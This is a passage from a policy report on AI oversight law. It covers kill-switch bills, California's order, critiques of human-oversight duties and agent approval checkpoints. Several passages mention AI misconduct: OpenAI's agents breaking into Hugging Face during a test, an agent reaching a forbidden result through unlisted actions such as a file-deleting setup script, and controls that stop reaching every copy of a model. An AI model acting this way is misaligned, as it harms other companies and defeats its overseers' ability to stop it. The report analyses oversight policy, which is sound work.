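Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It recommends limiting an agent's tools and access before deployment and defining the checkpoints at which a person must approve an action. Like the other two documents, it is voluntary, but a customer may write such advice into a contract, or a court may consider it when deciding whether a company was careless.

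### American shutdown proposals

By late November 2026, the US Congress had not passed a law requiring AI companies to be able to shut down their models. Three measures from that year would lead towards one:

| Measure | Status | Who would decide to stop a model | What it requires of AI companies now |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | In committee on 26 November | The company, or the government in an emergency | Nothing |
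| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | Attempt to fast-track it failed on 16 September | The company | Nothing |
| California's executive order | In force since 18 September | Not settled | No shutdown control |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has the most detailed requirements. It covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving its users to an earlier version.

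After a serious incident, the department could order the company to take any of these steps, in proportion to the danger. The company would carry out the order, and officials would then audit or inspect the company to verify that it had done so. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

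The bill was a response to the attack on Hugging Face, yet it might not have covered that attack. An incident counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that OpenAI had also not released the model. A lawyer could argue that a test is no longer structured once the agents have broken into another company, but it would be safer to settle this in the bill's text. Read literally, the revenue condition would also exclude a company's newest model, because that model earned nothing the previous year.

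Lieu, the Democratic congressman who introduced the bill with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, writes that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." He bases his case on the order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. The government had to use an export rule that was not designed for AI emergencies, with no defined thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

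Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough to stop an intrusion. He also told Reason, in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that companies might do only what the law requires, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". His first objection has less force against the duty to maintain a shutdown control than against the emergency orders, because a company could use the control without waiting for an order.

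The Senate bill, from Republican John Kennedy, would leave it entirely to the developer to decide whether to stop a model. Kennedy asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and fellow Republican Rand Paul objected. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul feared that an open-ended requirement would reach search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could cause further delay. Paul's objection blocked passage by unanimous consent, but the Senate did not vote the bill down.

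Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't, someone will have to reintroduce the bill in the next Congress. Democrats will control both chambers then, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cautions that the scope and timing of any law are uncertain while a Republican is president.

California Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order binds state agencies and told them to report by 16 November on whether a mandatory kill switch was feasible, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). Newsom had vetoed a bill containing a mandatory kill switch in 2024, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026).

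The order seeks advice on having an independent organisation continually check that the switch works (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026). Continual checks would address one weakness of a shutdown requirement, which is that a company can install a control and then change its systems so that the control no longer reaches every copy of a model. The order also seeks advice on whether the state should count loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face attack as critical safety incidents under its law.

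### Whether oversight duties make bad systems acceptable

Some critics think that a legal duty of human oversight can do harm even when companies obey it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, examined 41 such policies. He argues that they rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people generally can't do well. He also argues that the promise of a human check makes it easier for agencies to adopt algorithms that would be unacceptable without one, so the public is left unprotected from a flawed algorithm if the check doesn't work.

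Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies, which would have to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. The public would be able to review the evidence. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a similar complaint that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

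Defenders of the AI Act can answer the charge that human oversight replaces all other protection. High-risk systems must also meet requirements for accuracy, data quality and risk management, and Article 14 is aimed particularly at the risks that remain. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires anyone to publish how many errors the overseers catch, so Green's doubt about whether oversight works is still justified. Dropping the oversight duty would not fix this, because a flawed system would then have no human check at all. Requiring deployers to test their overseers with planted errors would come closer to what Green proposes.

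### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident, protecting the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This happens when the operator is the most visible person involved but had little control. One of her cases is Air France 447, where public attention focused on the pilots' mistakes more than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

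The 2018 Uber crash shows how hard it can be to divide responsibility between an operator and a company. Arizona prosecutors charged the backup driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but found no basis for charging Uber. Federal investigators concluded that the driver's inattention had caused the crash. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation produces. The driver was partly at fault, but Uber had given her a monitoring job that people are known to do badly.

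Article 26 gives overseers some protection because it obliges the deployer to give them authority and support. A company that blames its operator may have to explain why the operator had no time or no working control. Advice to name a responsible person can instead expose that person to blame if the company gives them only a title. A fair inquiry would ask whether the named person could have met the timing condition with the information and access they had that day.

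### Should the law require approval of every action?

Anthropic argues in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* that requiring people to approve each action would slow agents down without necessarily making them safer. It would prefer rules that focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene when it matters. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position because it sells agents that are more useful when they interrupt people less.

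Its evidence still deserves weight because its paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands. However, Yan's independent study found that requiring approval for every action gave slightly better protection than an AI reviewer and clearly better protection than rules that users set themselves.

The AI Act does not require human approval of every action, and the official guidance on agents reserves approval mainly for actions with serious consequences. The practical dispute is whether rules should prescribe particular checkpoints or let companies choose their own method.

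An agent can delete a database in a second, so a person who is only watching cannot intervene in time, but a prescribed checkpoint holds the action until the person decides. A few checkpoints also take much less attention than constant approval. If an agent takes 500 actions a day and a person spends ten seconds on each, approvals take 83 minutes and get very little thought. If only five of those actions send money or delete records, the person can spend two minutes on each and finish in ten. An inspector can also test a checkpoint by having the agent attempt the action without approval, but judging whether a user was "in a position" to intervene is much harder.

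A fixed rule would also prevent companies and users from removing checkpoints for convenience, for example by switching on automatic approval for everything.

Anthropic's objection is more persuasive against a long or badly chosen list. An agent may reach a forbidden result through unlisted actions, such as running a setup script that deletes the same files. Lawmakers also revise lists slowly, while agents gain new tools every few months. A law could avoid some of these problems by requiring checkpoints for actions with certain effects, such as permanently destroying records, and leaving the specific commands to technical standards.

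Even a well-placed checkpoint depends on the person's judgement, and Anthropic's testers did badly even before they had seen many requests. For the most harmful actions, an automatic block that a second person has to lift would probably be safer than one person's approval.
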